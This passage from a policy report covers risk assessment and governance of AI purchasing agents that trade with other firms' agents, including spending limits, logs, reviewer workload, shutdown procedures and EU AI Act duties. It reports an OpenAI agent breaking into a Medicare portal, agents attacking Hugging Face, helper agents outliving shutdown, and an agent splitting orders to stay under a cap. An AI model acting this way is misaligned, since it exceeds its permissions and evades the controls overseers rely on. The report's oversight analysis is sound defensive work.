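These figures cover only the company's own money. A supplier that has already shipped a gearbox when the company cancels may have to pay for transport both ways and sell the gearbox again. The right to cancel moves part of the loss to the supplier, who may raise prices or refuse the arrangement. The company can set a daily limit by itself, but it needs the marketplace or the suppliers to grant a right to cancel. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another on its own. Reversal depends on cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which work at human speed.

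The sums also leave out harm to rival buyers. If the faulty agent outbids an independent garage for the last gearbox of its kind and the company cancels the order the next day, the garage may already have bought a more expensive one elsewhere.

As with the 40 hospitals, 40 companies that receive the same faulty update could each stay within a $300,000 limit and together place $12 million of bad orders. They may also all cancel on the same morning. Suppliers could then be left with parts they had ordered specially to meet the apparent demand, even though every buyer's limits worked as planned.

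An inexpensive purchase can cause serious harm. A brake hose of the wrong specification might cost $60 and fail on the road. A spending limit would not prevent that, so the company could exclude brake and steering parts from the agent's job or have a mechanic approve each one. For scarce parts, it could limit the agent to ordering a week's normal use. The assessment should also cover how the company would find out about any harm to each group outside it.

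### How a limit can fail

A limit can fail even after someone has corrected it. In Reid and colleagues' example of the hardware buyer, the company cut the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent overspent because it had checked its limit only at the start. Because the seller is another organisation, the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

An assessor who checked the company's permissions system just before the deal closed would have seen a $10,000 limit and could reasonably have marked it as known. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should seek confirmation before committing to the final deal, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period. More generally, they want systems to check an agent's authority at every sensitive action, especially after a delay, and to interrupt a task when its permissions change.

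The workshop chain could have the same problem on a larger scale. If it lowers the cap from $5,000 to $3,000 while 40 negotiations are open, the agent could exceed the new cap by up to $80,000 in total. The payment system would block the payments, but the agent might already have accepted the suppliers' offers, so the company could still owe the money. The $5,000 in the table is therefore a known limit on what the agent can pay, but not on what it can agree to pay. To fix this, the company needs to check the current cap when the agent accepts an offer. It can test this check by lowering the cap during a practice negotiation.

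An agent can also stay within a limit while defeating its purpose. For example, it could buy a $9,000 engine as two $4,500 orders if the supplier offers to split the invoice. Both orders would still count toward the daily limit, but only if that limit applies to the whole company. If each running copy of the agent has its own allowance, three copies can spend $450,000 a day.

### What to record

Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full chain of an agent's work, including its actions, the messages it exchanges, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message, because a misunderstanding may not show in the message itself. For each order, the workshop chain could keep:

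- the workshop's original request;
- the version of the model and of its instructions;
- the quotes that the agent received, and how it read the quantity and units;
- the spending limit in force when it accepted the offer;
- the running copy of the agent that placed the order, and anyone who approved it;
- the supplier's order number;
- what actually arrived.

The workshop has to supply the last item, because the agent's record may show a completed order even when the box contains the wrong part. The supplier's order number makes it possible to match the two companies' records later.

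Staff also need a few figures to check every day, such as total spending, orders per hour, repeated orders and the share of orders from new suppliers. A sudden rise in any of them would be a reason to look at individual orders while the company can still cancel them.

### How much people can review

If a buyer needs four minutes to check an order properly, 100 orders take 6 hours and 40 minutes. One person could do this but would have little time for anything else. If the agent's volume tripled and the company added no staff, the buyer would have only 80 seconds for each order. The assessment would still list the approval step, but the buyer would catch fewer mistakes.

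Reid and colleagues explain that reviewers come to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, and that repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each, and how often they escalate or overrule a decision. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agent down, pause less urgent work or add reviewers.

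These figures can be ambiguous. If buyers overruled 5 per cent of orders in March and none in June, the agent may have improved, or the buyers may have stopped checking. Planting a few known mistakes among the requests helps to distinguish the two.

The workshop chain could ask the buyer to approve only orders above $2,500, orders from new suppliers and orders for scarce parts. If that came to 15 orders a day, the buyer would need an hour to review them. The buyer could spend another 40 minutes checking ten of the remaining orders, chosen at random, within the 24 hours in which the company can cancel them. Random checks may catch mistakes that nobody anticipated when writing the approval rules.

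Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work. IMDA links the loss of such skills to business continuity. If the agent stops working one morning, someone at the company still has to know which supplier can deliver brake pads by noon.

### Who may stop the agent

A reviewer who can reject an order but can't stop the agent may have to keep rejecting its orders. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, withdraw its access to tools, roll back actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual operation.

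At the workshop chain, any buyer on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. An unnecessary stop means a few hours of manual ordering, but the agent could spend up to $150,000 in a day while a buyer waits for permission. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so the company can reserve that decision for the agent's named owner. If the agent trades at night and at weekends, the company also needs someone who can stop the agent then.

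Stopping the main agent may not be enough. Reid and colleagues warn that the helper agents it started can keep running after it shuts down. They recommend passing the shutdown on to all helpers and giving each one a time limit. The main agent may also have left bids that suppliers can still accept, so the shutdown procedure should include withdrawing them. The company can test the procedure by stopping the agent during a practice negotiation.

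### The Medicare portal and the cost of finding out late

The workshop chain's calculations depend heavily on the assumption that staff would notice a serious fault within two days. An Australian case shows how wrong such an assumption can be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent in internal training and evaluation, so it was the operator as well as the model provider. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the portal, was an affected third party.

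Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the public announcement. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
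| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

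(Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the incident to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

About two-thirds of the time between the agent's action and OpenAI's email had passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI already had records of what the agent did. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company began to review its earlier activity only after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs.

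OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency. It wrote to an address where members of the public report security problems, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised and accepted that the company should have handled its response better. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI also conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

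The delay mattered because Services Australia could not fix a weakness it didn't know about. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent found a way in, and an attacker could have found it too. However, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

The first notice also turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. Eight days later, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An early notice is bound to contain gaps, so the operator should say which points it has not finished checking and correct the notice when it learns more.

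A company that buys spare parts would probably notice trouble sooner than OpenAI did, since it receives invoices and has only 100 orders a day to check. OpenAI's 54-day delay is still a good reason to test the two-day assumption. The company could plant a wrong order and see how long staff take to find it.

The company can also prepare its notices before launch. It needs an urgent contact at the marketplace and at each regular supplier, and a rule for when to send a first warning. A warning within an hour might stop a lorry from leaving. The company doesn't know which garages its agent has outbid, so it would have to ask the marketplace to pass the warning on to them.

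### Events that reopen the assessment

IMDA advises organisations to reassess the risks whenever monitoring reveals an anomaly. It also recommends a formal process for managing changes, because even a small change can have a large effect in a complex system. The workshop chain can list the relevant events in advance and decide what to do about each.

| Event | Entries that may no longer hold | Response |
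|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Failure rate | Repeat the tests and return to stage 1 |
| A new tool or permission | Largest possible loss; people affected | Update the description and test the limits again |
| A new class of counterparty, such as suppliers from outside the marketplace | Failure rate; right to cancel | Begin with small orders that a person approves |
| Volume 25 per cent above the assessed level | Monthly failures; reviewers' workload | Redo the sums before raising any limit |
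| An anomaly, or an incident at another user of the same agent | Any of them | Search past logs for the same fault |

Volume needs its own trigger because it can grow without anyone making a decision. At 300 orders a day, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent means 45 bad orders a month, worth up to $225,000 under the cap. If volume rises by 5 per cent a month, no single month looks unusual, but volume doubles in a little over a year. The company should therefore compare current volume with the figure in its assessment, not with last month's.

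The company can ask in its contract for notice of new model versions, but it should also record the version each day if the software shows it.

The company also has to decide whether the agent keeps working during a reassessment. If only the volume has risen, the agent can continue under the old daily limit while a buyer handles the extra orders. After a change of model, the agent can go back to ten orders a day. At that limit, a two-day fault would involve at most $30,000.

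## What governance bodies could require of operators, providers and platforms

The workshop chain left three entries in its assessment blank because it could not get the facts from those who held them. It could ask suppliers which models their agents ran on, but it could not make them answer. A legislator, a regulator or a marketplace with its own entry rules could require suppliers to disclose this information.

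Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk, and where nobody can, but make no policy recommendations. Few of the proposals below are law. They come mainly from the Mila brief by Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Existing duties and where they stop

Suppose the hospital lets its purchasing agent choose temporary nurses, and a staffing agency responds with its own agent. Choosing nurses probably makes the hospital's agent a high-risk system under the AI Act, in which case four articles of the Act place duties on the company that supplied it. A voluntary code adds commitments for some companies that train models.

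| Duty | Status | What the provider must do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Law, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks | The provider has no access to most outside agents |
| Article 13, information | Law, from the same date | Explain the system to the organisations that deploy it | Counterparties receive nothing |
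| Article 72(2), monitoring | Law | Analyse performance and, where relevant, interaction with other AI systems | Each provider studies only its own system's contacts |
| Article 73, incident reports | Law | Report serious incidents to a national authority | Each report rests on one provider's logs |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Consider collusion and miscoordination when identifying risks | It covers a few model providers, which report to the EU's AI Office |

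Nugteren points out that providers can hardly claim that interactions between agents are unforeseeable now that open protocols exist for them. But Article 9 doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The hospital would therefore receive instructions for its own agent, but the staffing agency, whose agent has to deal with the hospital's, would not receive them.

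The duty to analyse interactions is the most promising of the four. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, it also covers interactions with other devices and software, so it includes an ordering service without any AI. But no mechanism lets two providers combine what they find. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The Commission could use that template to ask providers which other companies' agents their system interacts with most often.

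Incident reports have a similar limit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes them as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. But suppose a ward is short of nurses for a night because the hospital's agent is waiting for a confirmation that the staffing agency's agent has already marked as sent. Each provider would find an ordinary exchange in its logs, and perhaps nothing to report. If the model's tendencies contributed, its provider would report to the AI Office and the system provider would report to a national authority, so neither office would have a full account.

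The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems apply only later, so authorities may receive few reports before December 2027.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion and miscoordination among the possible sources of risk that a company takes into account when it identifies its model's systemic risks. Nugteren overstates this in writing that the Code lists them as propensities "requiring evaluation". The four risks that every signatory must examine are mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code mentions tools for safe "ecosystems of AI agents" only as one example of a safety measure. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that it leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for harm that arises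 only between agents. The European Commission says that the chapter containing these provisions concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

### Nine candidate requirements

| Requirement | Status in late 2026 | What it would supply | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of tested and untested interactions | Proposal | Evidence of how an agent behaves with others | Providers |
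| Verifiable agent identifiers | Standards in development; law only for contact with people | Who is on the other side | Platforms and agent providers |
| Interaction logs | Law for a high-risk system's own logs; proposal for logs that match across companies | What happened after a handoff | Every company in the chain |
| Joint testing | Proposal | How particular agents react to one another | Platforms or regulators |
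| Shared incident reports | Law for serious incidents; proposal for near misses and outsiders' reports | How agents fail elsewhere | Authorities and reporting companies |
| Monitoring of agent populations | Proposal; law in US securities trading | How many agents act alike | Platforms and model providers |
| Autonomy or tool access as a trigger | Proposal | An assessment where none is due today | Operators |
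| Default limits | Guidance | A substitute for a missing estimate | Operators |
| Liability or insurance | Law in part; proposal as a substitute for assessment | Compensation after harm | Operators, through premiums |

### Statements of what was and was not tested

Nugteren wants the Commission to make providers document how their agents behave under competitive and cooperative pressure, which protocols they use and where their action space ends. A provider that had not tested its agent with other agents would have to say so explicitly. For the hospital's purchasing agent, a useful statement might contain four lines:

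- Tested: 2,000 purchases from four simulated sales agents on two families of models, in June 2026.
- Tested: late, missing and contradictory confirmations.
- Not tested: more than three sellers at once, negotiations longer than a day, other companies' live agents.
- Valid for: version 4.2 with the standard ordering tools.

The hospital could then run the missing tests itself or limit its agent to three sellers. The Code already has a similar requirement for models. Signatories must explain their assumptions about how customers will build a model into larger systems and name foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. However, they send this report to the AI Office, not to the hospital.

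Providers would bear the cost, mostly for writing up tests they should be running anyway. They could object that a list of untested situations shows attackers where to start. That is a fair reason to share some details, such as the exact message that confused an agent, only with customers and authorities who have agreed to confidentiality, but it doesn't justify hiding that an agent was never tested with a fourth seller.

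Box-ticking may be less of a problem than it seems. A provider could truthfully write "not tested with third-party agents" with no effort, but even that would help a reviewer, who would then give the provider's tests no weight as evidence about interactions. A fixed format that includes versions and numbers of runs would also make it obvious which providers had tested nothing.

Operators would still need bargaining power to get more than the minimum. Nugteren suggests that the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, write model clauses on identification, logging and coordination. A small clinic could then attach these clauses to its tender, even though it can't negotiate with a large software firm.

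### Verifiable agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's messages or actions that shows an agent is involved and, in stronger versions, which one. Chan and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on visibility, list three design choices: which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent. For example, a rule might require identifiers on purchases but not on every search for a price.

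Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger version in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Someone checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to one running copy of an agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. Other bodies can certify facts about that copy, such as which tools it can use, and the copy's identifier links these certificates. If the workshop chain's agent outbid a garage by mistake, the marketplace could use the identifiers to pass on a warning.

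EU law covers only part of this. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 counted exchanges of actions as interaction and required an agent to identify itself wherever it was likely to meet a person. The Commission published the final version in July as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Its accompanying answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, exclude systems that communicate only with other machines from the duty. Article 50 therefore requires that a human salesperson at the wholesaler be made aware that the hospital's buyer is an AI, but it gives the wholesaler no such right when its sales agent handles the order.

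Standards may fill the gap, though all the measures described here are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and consulted on how to identify and authorise agents. Nugteren wants Europe's standards bodies to cover identifiers, authentication and logging across providers. Singapore's framework and joint guidance from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also treat agents' identity as a basic control.

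Privacy is a serious objection. If people let agents shop, bank and book doctor's appointments for them, a record of what those agents do would reveal a lot about their lives. Chan and colleagues answer that an identifier need not reveal a name. It can show a counterparty only that a real person or company is responsible, while an intermediary keeps the name for use in legal proceedings.

Small developers worry instead that a dominant marketplace could accept only certificates from its own partners. An open standard with several competing issuers would reduce that risk, but a competition authority would still have to watch for it. Identifiers are also of little use until many services recognise them, so the first companies to adopt them bear costs before anyone benefits.

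### Interaction logs that investigators can join

The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require different companies' logs to be compatible. Nugteren proposes structured records of agents' interactions, detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events after an incident. The records would be more detailed and kept longer where the risk is higher.

Each company could keep its own log if both recorded the same transaction number, the time, and the quantity and units as each agent read them. An investigator could then spot a mix-up between boxes and cartons in minutes, and the companies would not have to share the rest of their records with each other.

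Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to this requirement than cost. If each order takes 100 kilobytes, the workshop chain's roughly 18,000 orders over six months fill less than two gigabytes. But model companies sell their services to business customers with a promise that nobody keeps their data. In 2024 Chan and colleagues noted that Google's "no logging" option deleted records after 72 hours. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare incident, so logs deleted after 72 hours would have been useless to its investigators.

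Sharing agents' logs also raises a privacy problem, because a log may show what the agent's user bought and wrote. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party only the detail it needs. A regulator might receive totals routinely, records without names on request, and identities only after an independent adjudicator has agreed. This is slower than open access. The delay seems acceptable for most investigations but is too long during an attack, so the companies need a separate emergency channel.

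### Joint testing run by platforms or regulators

Nugteren asks the Commission to require tests of how agents interact wherever deployment with other agents is foreseeable, including tests in sandboxes that several providers share. She wants pilots before binding standards because nobody yet knows which tests predict problems.

A marketplace is the natural host for a testing sandbox because it can require a test for entry and already knows which agents will interact. It could recover the cost through its fees. In an open environment without a host, a public authority would have to provide the sandbox, funded by taxpayers or a levy on providers.

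A host can test each agent against a panel of five reference agents, one of them hostile, instead of against every other agent. For 50 agents, this takes 250 pairings rather than 1,225, and each new agent adds only five. This saves small firms a great deal of work. But developers will tune their agents to the panel, a weakness it shares with simulated counterparties, so the host should change some of the panel's members without notice.

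Suppliers will object that repeated tests expose their lowest price, and competition lawyers will object that rivals may learn how each other's agents set prices. A neutral host can address most of these concerns by limiting the number of runs, replacing real prices with invented ones and giving each company only the failures that concern it. These restrictions make the tests more informative about misunderstandings and runaway loops than about bargaining. A regulator that wants to know whether sellers' agents collude has to run a separate test and withhold the detailed results from the sellers.

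### Reports of incidents and near misses

Rare failures are much easier to find in a shared record. Suppose a misunderstanding spoils one order in 5,000 and each of 40 hospitals places 1,000 orders a year. Any one hospital has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the failure that year, while the 40 together can expect eight cases.

Nugteren proposes that authorities set out when providers have to investigate together and what they must share. Nugteren also proposes letting people outside the companies submit substantiated reports of suspected failures between agents, which the draft guidance on Article 73 does not provide for. A care home's manager could not prove that software emptied the shelf, but if 12 care homes reported empty shelves on the same Monday, an authority would have a reason to ask the wholesaler for its logs.

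The Code of Practice contains useful parts of such a system. Samwald and colleagues include near misses in the information that model providers must consider, and state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They also note that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, which is a reason to prepare the records beforehand. These commitments do not apply to the wholesaler or the software firm that built its agent.

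Authorities currently often have to ask for information after an incident has happened. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report from November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU.

Companies fear for their reputation, and a public report may expose a weakness that other operators haven't fixed. An authority can delay publication until a fix is available and remove names from reports of near misses. It would also receive many reports about what turn out to be ordinary shortages or human mistakes, and the main cost would be staff to sort them. A scheme without enough staff would be worse than none, because companies would assume that somebody was looking for patterns in the reports.

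### Monitoring whole populations of agents

An operator cannot tell how many other agents will order the same product on the same day. Chan and colleagues propose monitoring that combines information from many agents and flags joint activity that passes a threshold. Correlated price movements might indicate collusion, and thousands of agents moving money in the same direction might indicate a coming crash. The monitor can analyse activity as it happens without storing it, which reduces the privacy risk but leaves investigators with less to examine afterwards.

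The United States has built a full record of this kind for its stock market. After the Flash Crash, regulators spent months assembling data from separate exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to create a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order in shares and options from origin to execution or cancellation and links each order to a customer.

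The SEC approved the detailed plan only in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, brokers began to report in 2020, and the customer database was not complete until 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year afterwards. Exchanges and brokers disputed who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement. Also in 2025, the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth because of privacy concerns.

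The audit trail shows that a population-wide record is technically possible, even in a market with billions of messages a day, but it is a discouraging precedent in most other respects. The project took over a decade even though stock trading already had registered brokers, a small number of exchanges and a settled definition of an order, none of which exist for agents that buy gloves, book lorries and answer emails.

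Reporting totals would take much less work than keeping detailed records on every participant. A marketplace could publish how many agents bought a type of product in the past hour and how many of them ran the same software. Model providers could add figures for their own customers. Regulators could require detailed records only on the largest participants, as the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission does when it collects identifying information on traders above a set threshold.

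Even order totals can raise competition law problems if they let a few sellers infer one another's plans. Publishing the totals a week late solves that problem but makes them useless for preventing a shortage in the next few days. It may be better for the marketplace to monitor the totals live and slow orders when they surge, without revealing who placed them.

Agents that run on their owners' machines remain hard to detect. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments from the computing power they use, but a thousand people running OpenClaw on their own computers would not stand out.

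### Autonomy or tool access as a trigger for assessment

Most duties to assess don't apply to the hospital's purchasing agent because buying gloves is not a sensitive field. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, argued in 2025 that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify additions to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Yousefi and colleagues, whom Nugteren cites, go further and propose a "Risk Jump", which would make any highly autonomous system high-risk whatever its field.

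Nugteren supports thresholds but rejects a yes-or-no test for autonomy. She would look at whether an agent can start work long after its last instruction and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that can only query a search engine would stay below the threshold, but one with access to a bank account and a mailbox might not.

There are two legal obstacles. The Commission's power under Article 7 to add high-risk uses appears to cover only fields already on the list, so a rule for every field would probably need new legislation. And high-risk status alone would not require a private wholesaler to write an impact assessment, because Article 27 covers only certain kinds of operator. Unless lawmakers changed that article too, the trigger would mainly create work for providers.

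Small firms would feel the cost most, as a shop could cross the threshold by connecting its bookkeeping agent to a payment service. Lawmakers could allow a one-page assessment for agents under a low spending cap. Operators might also split an agent's tools among several agents to stay below the threshold, so lawmakers could count the tools of all the agents that work on one task. There is no agreed measure for the threshold. Lawmakers could use a list of tools that commit money, change other people's records or send messages to strangers. This would be cruder than a score for autonomy, but an inspector could check it.

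### Default limits where the assessment has gaps

A regulator could let operators accept a preset limit instead of providing an estimate. For example, an operator that can't say which counterparties its agent will deal with might have to approve every order from a new one. If an operator doesn't know how quickly it would notice a fault, it might have to accept a low daily cap.

Existing guidance is similar but less demanding. Singapore's IMDA recommends gradual release, and the Five Eyes agencies favour starting with limited access and low-risk tasks. The Code of Practice comes closest for models. Its signatories commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertain assessments and safeguards that may fail.

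A spending cap would make agents less useful to operators, and a single figure would suit few operators well. A cap of $10,000 a day would be too low for the workshop chain to function and too high to protect a village garage. The regulator could instead define the cap as a share of each operator's normal spending, and raise it as the operator supplied evidence.

An operator may also prefer not to investigate if the default limit that applies without an assessment is tolerable. The default therefore has to be stricter than the limit an honest assessment would usually support. A small firm might still be better off accepting the default, since following it costs less than hiring an assessor.

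To prevent 40 hospitals from emptying a warehouse together, which individual caps cannot do, a marketplace can limit the share of a scarce product that all agents combined may take in an hour. If that limit were 20 per cent of the stock, the care home's manager would have most of the morning to phone in an order.

### Liability or insurance in place of assessment

Some economists and lawyers would rather let operators decide for themselves and pay for any damage. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for certain AI harms, with compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Chan and colleagues mention insurance only as one of several ways to get companies to trust one another's agents.

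Insurance is appealing because insurers have their own reasons to ask good questions, so officials would not have to guess which harms matter. An insurer would want to see the workshop chain's daily limit before setting a premium, and would charge more if nobody had tested the limit.

The EU's revised product liability rules provide part of the foundation. They treat software as a product and apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property or lost data, so the rules would not help a care home that paid more for its gloves. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

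The larger weakness of liability is that a victim first has to notice the harm and trace it to an agent. Shared logs and identifiers would make claims easier, so liability depends on some of the requirements it is supposed to replace.

Insurers also face correlated losses. Suppose an insurer covers 40 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that causes a $300,000 loss. The expected loss is $120,000 a year whether or not the faults are independent. But if the same update would cause all 40 faults, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $12 million at once. It then needs far larger reserves, and will either raise premiums to fund them or exclude such faults from its policies. Insurance looks most useful for ordinary mistakes with an identifiable victim, and least useful for the harms that a single operator's assessment is also most likely to miss.

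### What to require first

A regulator with little money could start with the statements and the logs. Either is useful even if only one provider or one pair of companies adopts it, and both supply evidence for the other measures. Identifiers need wide adoption, which public bodies could encourage by requiring them in their own purchases. Counts of agents would best start in a few markets where shortages hurt people, such as medical supplies. A universal record modeled on the securities audit trail should wait until someone can define what an agent's "order" is outside a stock exchange.

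### Questions for a reviewer

Market surveillance authorities will soon receive assessments on a standard form. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for the Article 27 assessment in November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which does not mention other organisations' agents, but a reviewer can still ask about them.

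1. Through which channels could an outside agent reach this one, including channels meant for people?
2. Who is the most distant person or organisation that the agent could harm, and why did the operator stop there?
3. Is the version in the assessment the version in use today?
4. Which interactions did the provider and the operator test, with how many different counterparties and over how many days?
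5. Who or what judged the test results, and how many planted failures did that judge find?
6. How much could the operator lose if every transaction failed together, and how much could others lose?
7. Which limits does software outside the model enforce, and can the operator show a failed attempt to exceed each one?
8. How long would staff take to notice a fault, and have they ever tried to find a planted one?
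9. Who can stop the agent at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and whom would that person warn?
10. Which events would reopen the assessment, and who is watching for them?
11. What does the operator not know, who might know it, and did the operator ask?

The last answer deserves the most attention. If an agent trades with strangers and its assessment lists no unknowns, the operator has probably recorded a guess as fact. A reviewer could pick one figure stated without doubt, such as the two days until staff notice a fault, and ask for the record that supports it.

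Operators will stop admitting gaps if reviewers punish every admission. For each unknown, the reviewer should look for a limit that would keep the damage tolerable if the truth turned out to be bad. "We don't know which model the supplier's agent uses, so a clerk approves every order above $500" is a good entry. If the operator's agent can spend without a cap, the same admission is a reason to refuse approval.
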